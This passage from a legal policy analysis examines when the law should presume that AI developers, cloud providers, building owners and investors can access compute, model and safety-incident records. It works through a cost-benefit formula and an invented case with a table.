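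The effort and expense of getting the information have to be reasonable for the company concerned. Exporting a log that C1 already keeps might take an hour, but building a new monitoring system to answer one question would be an unreasonable expense under a standard like Rule 12b-21's.

Finally, the company needs to know in advance how it can rebut the presumption. A statute could list what evidence is enough, such as a dated request, the partner's refusal and the relevant contract terms. It should also say who has to persuade the court. Under Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the usual rule in US federal civil cases, the company only has to produce some evidence against the presumption, and the other side must still prove its case. Congress can write a stricter rule that makes the company prove it lacked access. This would help an authority that cannot observe what the partners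 share, but it would also punish more companies that really lacked access.

### An illustrative test

Even if all five conditions hold, the presumption may cost more than it is worth. A simple test is to presume access only if

p × d × m > (1 − p) × w + c

Here p is the chance that the company can obtain the information, d is how much the presumption raises the chance of a report when the company can obtain it, and m is the harm from a missed report. The presumption's drawbacks are w, the harm from wrongly presuming access, such as an unfair fine, and c, the cost of complying.

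As an invented example, suppose d is 0.5 and, in the same units, m is 100, w is 20 and c is 5. C1 operates the machines in J's building, and its lease lets it request the building's entry logs, so p is 0.9. The benefit is 0.9 × 0.5 × 100 = 45 and the cost is 0.1 × 20 + 5 = 7, so the law can presume that C1 has access. Investor I holds non-voting shares in D and is unlikely to learn about D's incidents, so p is 0.1. The benefit is 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5 and the cost is 0.9 × 20 + 5 = 23, so the law should not presume that I has access.

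With these figures, the presumption is worthwhile when p is above about 0.36. If an easy rebuttal process cut the cost of a wrong presumption from 20 to 5, the threshold would fall to about 0.18, and the law could fairly cover more companies.

The test can mislead when the possible harm is very large. If m were 1,000, the benefit of applying the presumption to investor I would rise to 50, well above the cost of 23. But D and C1 might already have to report the same incident, in which case pressure on investor I would add little. If it raised the chance of a report by only 0.02, the benefit would be 2. The right to the information should also be a separate requirement, because investor I cannot answer questions about records it cannot get, however large the possible harm.

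A duty to ask can be worthwhile even when a presumption is not. For a company with a 0.3 chance of getting the information and a d of 0.2, a presumption would have a benefit of 6 and a cost of 19. A duty to ask might cost 2 to comply with and another 1 if the request was pointless, for an expected cost of 2.7. It would be worthwhile even if it produced only half as many extra reports as the presumption.

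### The presumption in the invented case

The next table applies the conditions to each company in the invented case. It assumes that D's contracts give it both clouds' records about the machines it rents, that C1's lease gives it J's entry logs, and that C1 also sells D's model through its own service. It also assumes that each company has some legal duty to report on the subject, since a presumption is pointless without one.

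| Company | Compute use | Model access | Safety incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Presume access to both clouds' records of its use | Presume access to logs of its rented machines, but not to prompts sent through C1's service | Presume access to both clouds' alerts about its machines |
| C1 | No presumption about D's total; duty to ask before modifying D's model | No presumption about D's direct customers | Presume access to J's entry logs, but not to D's test results |
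| C2 | No presumption about D's total or C1's share | No presumption about copies of the model elsewhere | No presumption about events beyond its own machines |
| J | No presumption about chip-hours | No presumption | Impute what the building's operator knows about the site |
| Building's operator | No presumption about chip-hours | No presumption | No presumption about the network or the model |
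| Investor I | No presumption; possible duty to ask when it buys shares | No presumption | No presumption |

D's entries are the strongest because it pays for the machines and can negotiate over their records. For compute, it already has the clouds' bills. The exception is the prompts of C1's customers. If C1's terms promise those customers that the developer will not see their prompts, as AWS's do, D has no right to the prompts, and the authority should ask C1 instead.

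The presumption about alerts should not start D's clock the moment C1's system raises an alert. The law could instead require D to review the records every week and presume that D knows of an alert once the next review is due. If an alert appeared on day 0 and D skipped its review on day 7, the law would treat D as aware on day 7. If the contract required C1 to notify D within 24 hours, D would normally know by day 1.

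C1 has a weak claim on information about the model because it does not see D's code or tests and may build rival models. C2 is in the same position and also has no contract with C1.

The case for imputed knowledge applies only to J, a company that owns a building. If the building's operator manages the site on J's behalf, the operator is probably J's agent, and the law can treat J as knowing what the operator knows. Otherwise, J could avoid ever having to report by having no staff of its own. Under an exception in agency law, J would not be treated as knowing about a break-in that the operator hid to cover up its own negligence.

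Investor I can probably get J's security reports because it owns half of J and can block decisions, but J and the operator would already have to report a break-in. If p is 0.8 and a presumption against investor I raises the chance of a report by only 0.05, the earlier figures give a benefit of 4 and a cost of 9. Investor I would have even less to report from its stake in D.

If a developer hired an evaluation contractor, the law could reasonably presume that the developer had access to the transcripts and network logs of the tests it commissioned, because it could insist on those records in the contract. The same presumption would not be reasonable for the contractor's tests for other developers, because its confidentiality agreements would probably forbid it to share those records.

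### Avoiding knowledge and demanding too much

Companies might respond to a presumption by making sure they cannot get their partners' information. D could drop the right to C1's records from its next contract, and C1 could stop keeping them. Existing law on wilful blindness would cover few such cases. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires a defendant to believe a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. A developer that declined access to network logs two years before a theft would be very unlikely to meet that test.

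The comparison with similar companies is a better answer, since D would gain nothing by giving up a right that its competitors have. But if every company in the industry gave up such rights, none would fall short in the comparison. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring certain terms in every contract for a large training run and by making cloud providers keep certain logs. An authority could then check the contracts before anything went wrong. If a small developer could not get the required terms from a much larger provider, the provider should bear the penalty.

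The opposite worry is that D would demand everything C1 has, in case a court later decided that an overlooked record mattered. The 2017 draft on data breaches raised this concern. The think tank warned that immediate notice could make processors pass on every security incident without investigating, leading to mistaken reports. OneTrust thought the draft would have made contract negotiations more contentious.

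A short list of records would limit these demands. Suppose C1's systems raise 1,000 alerts a year about D's machines, and 20 of them involve a large transfer or unauthorised access to the weights. If each alert takes half an hour to check, D would spend 500 hours checking all 1,000 and 10 hours checking those 20. The presumption would cover only the 20 listed alerts. D might miss a theft that first showed up in one of the other 980, but it would not have broken the law by failing to request them.

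The list would also give D a reason not to collect more, because any extra records would add to what it actually knew, and it could no longer deny having seen them. Cautious lawyers might still ask for too much in the first years, until the authority published examples of requests it considered sufficient.
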